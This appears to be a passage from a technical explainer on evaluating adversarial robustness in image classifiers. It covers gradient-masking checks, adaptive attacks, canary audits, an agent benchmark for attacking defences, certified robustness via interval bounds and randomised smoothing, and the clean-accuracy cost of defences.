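To test for unstable predictions, the software draws 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the picture and computes

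$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right)$$

where L₀ is the loss at the picture and L_i is the loss at each random point. The indicator fires if V is at least 0.1.

The test for incomplete optimisation tracks the best loss found so far. If a 100-step attack raises that loss by 1.5 in total and by 0.03 in the last ten steps, those ten steps account for 2% of the increase, and the test flags the optimisation as incomplete.

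Pintor and colleagues found a fault called silent success in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. These versions returned the last picture even if an earlier one had fooled the model, so an evaluator could count a successful attack as a failure. Similarly, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it finds no adversarial example, which causes errors if an evaluator then tests the returned pictures on a different model.

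The order of the checks saves computation. The evaluator first checks a small sample for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because either would make a full attack pointless. After the full attack, the evaluator checks the next three indicators, applies the remedies and repeats the attack on the affected pictures. If none of these three indicators shows a problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator repeats it on a small sample with an unlimited budget.

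An indicator can detect a problem without identifying the right remedy. The ballot-paper network had zero gradients, but it had no filter for BPDA to replace, and a margin loss worked instead. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none. They acknowledge that the last two remedies in the table are hard to automate, because someone has to work out how the defence operates.

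### Building an adaptive attack

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how Tramèr's team checked claims of robustness. They read each paper and its code for reasons why the defence might still fail. They then usually built a loss that gradient descent could minimise, chose a method for minimising it, and repeated the process using what they had learned from each attempt.

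A small invented defence shows what these steps involve. Suppose a picture has four pixels, and a classifier answers "pig" when the following score is positive:

$$s(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4 - 0.9$$

A pig picture in which every pixel is 0.5 has a score of 0.1. An attacker with budget ε can lower the score by 10ε, so any budget above 0.01 is enough to cause an error.

The designer now adds a smoothing filter, which replaces the first two pixels with their average and does the same for the last two. An evaluator who attacks the classifier alone will lower pixels 1 and 3 and raise pixels 2 and 4. The filter cancels these changes. Even at ε = 0.5, when the attacked pixels are 0, 1, 0 and 1, the filter turns them all back into 0.5. This result fails the unlimited-budget test and triggers the indicator for transfer failure, even though the defence seems perfect.

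An evaluator can find the component that the defence depends on. Here it is the averaging, which removes any change that raises one pixel of a pair and lowers the other.

**Include it in the objective.** With the filter g in place, the score is

$$s(g(x)) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4) - 0.9$$

All four pixels now affect the score in the same direction, so the attacker lowers all of them. This reduces the score by 2ε and causes an error at any budget above 0.05. The filter helps, but it only raises the smallest successful change from 0.01 to 0.05.

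**An evaluator can make the objective easier to optimise.** Suppose the designer also rounds each average to the nearest 0.1, which makes the gradient through the defence zero. The attacker can use BPDA, which here computes the gradient through the averaging as usual but treats the rounding as if it changed nothing. The attack then lowers all four pixels to just below 0.45, the filter rounds them to 0.4, and the score becomes −0.1. The budget needed is again just over 0.05, so the rounding has added no robustness for this picture.

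Choosing the wrong substitute would have hidden this. The substitute has to respond to small changes in roughly the way the real filter does. Treating the whole filter as if it changed nothing would not do this, even though the filter's output and input are identical on this picture. It would drop the averaging from the gradient and bring back the attack that the filter cancels.

A defence may also include a detector that refuses suspicious pictures. Let m be the margin of the true class, which is negative when the classifier is wrong, and let d be the detector's score minus its threshold, which is negative when the detector accepts the picture. The attacker can minimise max(m, d), which is negative only if the attack fools both parts. Minimising m + d is less reliable because the sum can be negative even when the detector refuses the picture, for example when m = −5 and d = 1. The evaluator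 should also report how many unaltered pictures the detector refuses, since a detector that refuses everything can't be fooled.

### Auditing with mislabelled training pictures

Adversarial accuracy is an average over test pictures, so it does not show how easily the weakest cases fail. Jung and Szyller propose an audit that looks for such cases on purpose. They borrowed the idea from research on privacy, where auditors plant known records, called canaries, in a model's training data. Here a canary is a training picture with a deliberately false label. In the main version, the audit works as follows:

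1. Train a reference network on the original data. For each training picture, find the wrong class with the highest logit, known as the runner-up.
2. Estimate how far an attack could lower the margin m between the true class and the runner-up, using m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁. This is the worst-case formula for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights.
3. Take the 1% of pictures with the lowest estimates, which is 500 pictures for CIFAR-10, and change their labels to the runner-up.
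4. Train the defended network on the changed data, and keep only the canaries to which it gives the false label.
5. Run 20 steps of PGD towards the true label. If the network's answer changes to the true label, the canary counts as recovered.

Jung and Szyller tested three forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Training method | Attack success rate on test pictures | Canaries learned | Recovered, of those learned | Recovered, of all canaries |
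|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

With standard adversarial training, the attack recovered 91.10% of the learned canaries, but an ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.82% of correctly classified test pictures. Jung and Szyller take this gap as evidence that standard evaluation misses systematic failures. Recovery stayed between 88.45% and 91.10% over three training runs. Even when changes were limited to 4/255, the attack recovered 61.13% of the learned canaries.

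However, the attack success rate counts right answers that an attack makes wrong, while recovery counts wrong answers that an attack makes right. The canaries are also pictures identified as fragile using the reference network. The attack pushes them towards the class they really show, which correctly labelled training pictures support.

Jung and Szyller's control experiment helps separate these effects. They matched each canary with an ordinary training picture of the same class and a similar estimated margin, and left its label unchanged. The network misclassified 119 of these 500 pictures as the runner-up, and the attack recovered 118 of the 119. The attack needed an average change of 2.82/255, compared with 3.87/255 for the canaries. Recovery can therefore be easy without false labels. The researchers conclude that fragile pictures already exist in the data and that relabelling makes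 their failures appear more often.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that 36.82% understates the ordinary attack success rate. The network misclassified the 119 pictures before the attack, so they would count against clean accuracy. For a closer comparison, an evaluator would attack the matched pictures that the network classified correctly.

Recovery is also a poor way to rank defences. TRADES has the lowest rate among learned canaries, but it also learned nearly all the false labels. As a share of all canaries, recovery is almost the same for TRADES and standard adversarial training. In a separate experiment with standard adversarial training, Jung and Szyller put ten copies of each canary in the training data instead of one. The share of canaries learned rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, while recovery fell from 65.60% to 35.88%. A low rate can therefore mean that the network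 has memorised the false labels more firmly, rather than that it is more robust.

The audit is more useful for finding pictures to examine more closely. It needs access to the training process, so an evaluator who receives only a finished model cannot use it. Jung and Szyller also audited two defences with certificates and found no recovery within a certified region.

### Automating the work

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and most defences never receive an independent one. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers that proposed new defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures whether agents built on language models can carry out such attacks.

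The researchers began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that describe varied defences and have public code. They got the code running for only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 implementations of similar defences from a self-study course, where the code had been rewritten to be easy to analyse. For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures and must return altered versions within the budget. The attack succeeds if it lowers accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy.

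In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that their best ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the course exercises. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%.

An earlier version of the paper shows where agents got stuck. The researchers divided the task into four steps, and the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed them for the following numbers of real implementations:

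| Step | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a standard form | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Twenty of the 40 failures happened before the agent reached the gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming, which language models have since become much better at, so the 37% is probably well below what agents could achieve at the end of 2026. For attacks against language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help designed algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

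The benchmark's success rate does not measure the share of defences that are flawed. Even AutoAttack, a strong attack, would count as a failure against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, because it leaves the network with just over half of its clean accuracy. A slightly less robust network could count as broken even if its designers had reported its accuracy correctly. The classifier's accuracy under an agent's attack is more useful for checking a claim than the benchmark's verdict. If that accuracy is below the published figure and the altered pictures are within the budget, the published figure was too high, but an agent's failure shows very little about whether the claim is correct.

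Other tools automate a fixed procedure. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes open-source software that first looks for gradient masking, then runs attacks under several norms and reports the worst result. The evidence for this software is weak. Talluri reports that it detects 92% of masked configurations, but chose a detection threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 configurations. One of its three warning signs is an average input gradient larger than 0.1, which would miss the ballot-paper network, whose gradients were zero. The abstract also reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness over several norms, while the results section gives 11.2. The 23.5 points are the drop from accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks to accuracy under the worst norm, averaged over ten CIFAR-10 models.

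## Can robustness be proved instead of measured?

An attack can show that a classifier fails on a picture, but not that it never fails. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports that PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts could not fool a small network by changing a handwritten eight within ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network answer "two".

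A verifier works from the other side and tries to prove that no allowed change can make the prediction wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which it succeeds. Verifiers often fail to prove things that are true, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true adversarial accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound:

$$A_{\text{cert}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; A_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; A_{\text{attack}}(\varepsilon)$$

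RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with both its accuracy under attack and its proven accuracy at ε = 8/255. The network's clean accuracy is 44.73%. AutoAttack reduces this to 32.64%, and a verifier proves 32.24%. Only 40 of the 10,000 test pictures remain undecided, meaning that AutoAttack fails to fool the network on them but the verifier can't prove them robust. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained this network with a method called CROWN-IBP and measured 34.29% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. AutoAttack therefore narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and proven accuracy from 2.05 percentage points to 0.40.

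The lower and upper bounds on this network's robust accuracy also bound the gain from the defence. If an undefended model's accuracy falls to 0% under attack, replacing it with this network raises robust accuracy by between 32.24 and 32.64 percentage points.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each input value with the whole interval of values that the attacker can give it. It then computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each result. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, let μ be the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r their half-widths. The outgoing midpoints and half-widths are

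$$\mu' = W\mu + b \qquad\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Many networks follow each linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval.

Take a picture with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and a budget of 0.1. The intervals are [0.5, 0.7] and [0.2, 0.4]. A layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) \qquad\qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.2)$$

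Before the ReLU, the midpoints are 0.9 and 0.1 and both half-widths are 0.2, which gives the intervals [0.7, 1.1] and [−0.1, 0.3]. The ReLU changes the second interval to [0, 0.3].

Suppose the network's margin for the true class is h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. IBP combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ and gets a lower bound of 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1. The bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the picture, even though the true minimum is 0.1 and the classifier is robust here. The bound is too low because IBP bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, although both depend on the same pixels. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.5 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.7, so no single input can produce both.

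This loss builds up with depth. Suppose one linear layer computes the sum and the difference of two numbers, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results. The output is the original two numbers, but the intervals are now twice as wide. Ten such pairs of layers make them 1,024 times as wide.

CROWN, the other half of CROWN-IBP, keeps track of the shared pixels. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line above or below it and works backwards from the margin to the input. In the example, h₁ is always positive, so its ReLU has no effect. For h₂, the line above the ReLU gives h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2) + 0.075. Substituting this into the margin leaves

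$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 - 0.425$$

which is at least 0.05 over the allowed inputs. This certifies the picture. Running CROWN on every layer is slow, so CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the intermediate intervals and CROWN only for the final margin.

A complete verifier can give an exact answer. It splits the problem into cases, according to whether each uncertain ReLU is on or off, until it proves robustness or finds a counterexample. The problem is NP-hard, and the number of cases can grow exponentially, so evaluators set a time limit and count images that the verifier doesn't finish as not certified.

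### Training a network to be provable

Ordinary networks are nearly impossible to certify, even when they resist attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. They ran a complete verifier on ten images for up to 1,000 seconds each. It verified none, and they put the certified accuracy at about 0%. That figure reflects the verifier's limits and is not evidence that the network lacks robustness.

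Certified training makes a network's robustness easier to prove. It sets the true class's logit to the bottom of its interval and every other logit to the top, then minimises the cross-entropy loss on this worst case. This loss is an upper bound on the true adversarial loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound.

Networks adapt to the bound used in training. Gowal and colleagues compared plain IBP with a much slower exact solver on networks trained with IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56% of images and the solver certified 32.04%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

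A network can adapt so closely to the verifier used in training that a usually tighter verifier certifies fewer pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with IBP and found that IBP certified 26.66% of pictures at ε = 8/255, while CROWN certified only 17.32%. Certified accuracy thus depends on the verifier as well as the model. An evaluator can safely count a picture as certified if any of several verifiers proves it robust.

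### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing ignores the network's layers and turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the picture:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each colour value. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most likely class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

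$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.64 for p = 0.05. If σ = 0.5 and f classifies 90% of noisy copies as "pig" and 5% as "dog", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) ≈ 0.73.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. When an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Of all the classifiers that answer "pig" on 90% of the original cloud, the one whose share of "pig" answers falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, 1.28σ from the original picture. Even for this classifier, "pig" keeps a majority until the shift reaches 1.28σ. The proof requires no assumptions about f, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these two probabilities alone cannot guarantee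 a larger radius.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. The standard procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the picture to pick the likely top class and another 100,000 to estimate how often the classifier returns that class. The evaluator then calculates a lower confidence bound on p_A and assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to a single other class. This reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound used for p_A. Cohen and colleagues set the chance of an invalid certificate to at most 0.1% per picture.

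If "pig" wins 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.897 and R is 0.63. With 900 of 1,000 votes, R falls to about 0.55. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains and the picture counts as uncertified.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives R = 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports this effect on MNIST, where several methods certify over 90% of digits at a radius of 0.75 and no digits at 1.0. The drop comes from the number of samples, so it is weak evidence about the models.

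Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, so they used only 500 pictures, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of each picture. The classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker inside the certified radius may still be able to force an abstention by bringing the vote among the copies close to a tie.

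### The price in clean accuracy

The CROWN-IBP network's clean accuracy of 44.73% is 50 points below that of the undefended model on RobustBench. This overstates the price, because the undefended model is also a much larger network. Gowal and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They trained the same architecture in three ways on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64×64 pixels, with ε = 1/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Certified |
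|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 51.16% | 0% | – |
| Adversarial training | 48.48% | 29.97% | – |
| IBP | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

Here certified training lowered clean accuracy by 35 points, and the network was also much less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one. One likely reason is that certified training penalises wide intervals, even when the extra width comes from combinations of values that no input can produce. Keeping the intervals narrow then means losing useful features.

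Mixing the worst-case loss with the ordinary loss on unaltered images can reduce the drop in clean accuracy caused by certified training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With no weight on the ordinary loss, clean accuracy was 45.98% and certified accuracy 33.06%. When that weight fell from 1 to 0.5 during training, they were 54.53% and 30.45%. Accuracy under PGD hardly differed, at 34.58% and 34.26%, so part of the fall in certified accuracy may come from looser bounds.

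Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy, because f must classify very noisy pictures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3 they certified 12%, and the noise this required lowered clean accuracy to 44%.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Many recent deterministic results come from two approaches. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, combines IBP with training that imitates an adversarially trained network. LipNeXt, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), is a 1-Lipschitz network, which means that its output never moves further than its input does, measured in the ℓ2 norm. If a two-class version chose the class by the sign of a single score, a score of 0.5 would prove that no input change smaller than 0.5 could alter the prediction.

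| Data | Norm and budget | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

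SortNet is an older Lipschitz network that Melis and colleagues include for comparison. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 figures rely on extra training images from a diffusion model. Without those images, its best certified accuracy at 36/255 is 73.2%.

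Progress at the larger ℓ∞ budget has been slow. AD-CERT's 35.84% is only 0.56 points above well-tuned plain IBP. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new IBP-based methods in the same way and found them broadly comparable at 8/255. They report that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. In their experiments, tuning on held-out training images instead always gave worse results, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

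A model with higher certified accuracy is not always more robust. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist, the method from the "Empirically-Robust Teachers" paper, in their own setup at ε = 2/255. CC-Dist had 59.80% certified accuracy and 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, while AD-CERT had 65.20% and 68.38%. A model's true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so CC-Dist's could be above or below AD-CERT's.

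On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more images than Lipschitz networks do at large radii, although its guarantees are only probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 in 2019, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4%. Newer versions of smoothing use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these versions certify more ImageNet images than its own method but take 9 to 12 times as long.

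Some recent figures need more caution. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 at a radius of 1.5, below the sampling cap. It also reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 at a radius of 2, more than twice the cap for 100,000 samples. Certifying that radius by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of each picture. Unless the method uses a different kind of proof, the CIFAR-10 figure cannot be right.

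### What a certificate does not cover

An ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ certificate with a much smaller radius. On a 32×32 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.63 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.63/√3072, or about 2.9/255. On a 224×224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees less than 1/255, which is one colour step.

A proof covers only perturbations within its budget, so a classifier certified at 8/255 may still fail at 9/255. Many certified budgets are also tiny. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.65 steps each.

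**Errors in the implementation.** Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. LipNeXt needs weight matrices that preserve distances exactly. Hu and colleagues note that their fast update method introduces small errors, which they correct once per pass through the training data. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1%, the network could stretch them by 3.3%, and the certified radii would be too large by about that much. Attacking a certified model can expose such errors, so it is still worthwhile.

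Smoothing does not need the true label to certify a radius, so a picture of a pig can have a certified prediction of "airliner". Certified accuracy does not count such predictions as correct, because the evaluator has the labels. A user with a new picture has no label, so they learn only that small changes to the picture would not alter the prediction.

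## What does a defence gain and what does it cost?

A defence should raise adversarial accuracy, and it usually lowers clean accuracy. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at ε = 8/255, the undefended model has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% adversarial accuracy, a gain of 44 points under attack and a loss of almost 8 without one. The leaderboard's best network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy.

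The table shows the rise between those two networks. It includes the TRADES network and networks from teams led by Yair Carmon, Sven Gowal, Zekai Wang and ShengYun Peng. The adversarial accuracy given for each network is the best known figure.

| Network | Year | Extra training pictures | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry | 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
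| TRADES | 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon | 2019 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal | 2020 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Wang | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leaderboard has no entry from after 2024, but Wu, Song and colleagues presented a higher result at the AAAI conference in 2025, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their best network has 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack (74.94% in one of the paper's tables). It is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate, while most of the leaderboard's top networks are WideResNets, a type of convolutional network.

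This defended network is more accurate on unaltered pictures than the leaderboard's undefended model. That does not show that the defence has no drawbacks, because the defended network is about eight times as large and was trained on 50 million synthetic pictures as well as the real ones.

### What raised the scores

In 2020, Gowal's team trained a large WideResNet with and without extra real images. The extra images raised its adversarial accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

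Larger networks also helped. In 2021, the same team trained networks of three sizes on 100 million synthetic pictures, and accuracy under attack rose with size, from 58.50% to 63.38% to 66.10%. Two years later, Wang's team reached 70.69% with the largest architecture and half as many synthetic pictures, generated by a better diffusion model. Other training settings differed too, so picture quality may not explain the whole improvement.

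Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects together. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources used to train it:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants. The loss combines performance on unaltered and attacked pictures. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. In two versions of the fit, E is 0.48 and 0.52 for synthetic pictures that match the real ones perfectly, and 0.56 and 0.55 for pictures from one of the best generators.

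The law also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more pictures. With good pictures, network size and the number of pictures should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang's network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more pictures, and adversarial accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their network that reached 73.71% used more computation.

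The law predicts that adversarial accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect pictures. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the best network they trained. This extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude, so it is very uncertain. It also applies only to WideResNets trained in one particular way. Wu and colleagues have since done better with a different architecture and fewer, poorer synthetic pictures.

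### Could people do better?

AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three of the researchers labelled the attacked versions of these pictures and then the originals. GPT-4 labelled only the attacked versions.

The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures. Assuming they would also be right on all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the scaling law's limit.

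The researchers called a picture valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one labeller gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Fort had only two examples of attacks that changed what a picture shows. This study suggests such cases make up about 7% of the test set for this network. Excluding them raises its adversarial accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

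The agreement between the human result and the scaling law is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it seems. The attacks targeted the network, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. The three people also mislabelled the unaltered versions of more than a tenth of the 2,629 pictures, so the attack did not cause all their mistakes. The 79.49% is not comparable with other networks' scores, because the researchers looked for invalid pictures only among those this network got wrong.

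### Which undefended model?

How much clean accuracy a defence appears to lose depends on the undefended model it is compared with. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 defended models from RobustBench with that of several undefended references. Those taken from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results, included the best model, the median model and the best model available by the year the defended one appeared. Another reference was a model with the same or a similar architecture.

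The table gives the average difference in percentage points. The last column leaves out models for which Bunzel found only a similar architecture.

| Data and budget | Models | Best | Median | Best by that year | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −11.92 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −7.70 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
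| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −29.40 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −17.76 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

On average, defences lower clean accuracy by 3.5 to 17.5 points compared with an undefended model of matched architecture, and by 7.7 to 29.5 points compared with the best undefended model. Newer defences lower it less. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 5.85 points below the best undefended model, although this group includes MeanSparse, whose AutoAttack scores are too high.

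How much clean accuracy a defended model appears to lose depends on the reference. Wang's 2023 network has a clean accuracy of 93.25%, which is 1.5 points below RobustBench's undefended model, 2.1 below Bunzel's architecture match, 5.7 below the median on Papers with Code and 6.3 below the best. An evaluator who wants to know what the defence did to the network needs to compare it with the closest undefended match. Someone choosing a model to use also needs to compare it with the best undefended model, since they could use that instead.

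The choice of reference can change the decision. Suppose attackers alter a share q of the inputs. The defended model makes fewer errors overall when

$$q > \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{cost} + \text{gain}}$$

where the cost is the loss in clean accuracy and the gain is the rise in adversarial accuracy. For Mądry and colleagues' network, compared with RobustBench's undefended model, the threshold is 7.64/(7.64 + 44.04), or about 15% of inputs. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network it is 1.5%. But if the alternative is the best undefended CIFAR-10 model, with 99.50% clean accuracy and presumably 0% under attack, the threshold rises to 7.3%.

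Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models to undefended models by architecture, but 94 of these matches are proxies, which have a related architecture rather than the same one. For example, the proxy for the 70-layer WideResNet that Wang's team used is a 40-layer one with 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

One of the CIFAR-100 proxies looks wrong. Bunzel reports that the top CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its proxy, so the proxy's accuracy must be 95.34%. That is exactly the 40-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet that Bunzel matches directly has only 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The average of −17.47 is therefore probably too large, and the −13.96 from exact matches is more trustworthy, although it covers only ten models.

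### Separating the defence from everything else

Even when a defended model and its undefended match have the same architecture, their training can differ. Bunzel's undefended ImageNet reference models were trained with an older recipe, and many defended CIFAR models were trained on extra images that their undefended matches did not have. Both differences make the defence appear to reduce accuracy less than it does. This may be why one defended ImageNet model is 0.39 points more accurate than its match.

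Wu and colleagues tested one of these other factors, the training data, by training a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, with the same defence and different mixtures of real and synthetic pictures. With real pictures only, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. These rose to 94.40% and 73.77% when 90% of the pictures were synthetic. The change in data alone raised clean accuracy by 17 points, more than twice the drop that Mądry and colleagues' defence appears to cause.

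They also varied network size and training length:

| Network | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2, 85 million weights | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2, 302 million weights | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Training the smaller network for three times as long helped more than using a network with over three times as many weights.

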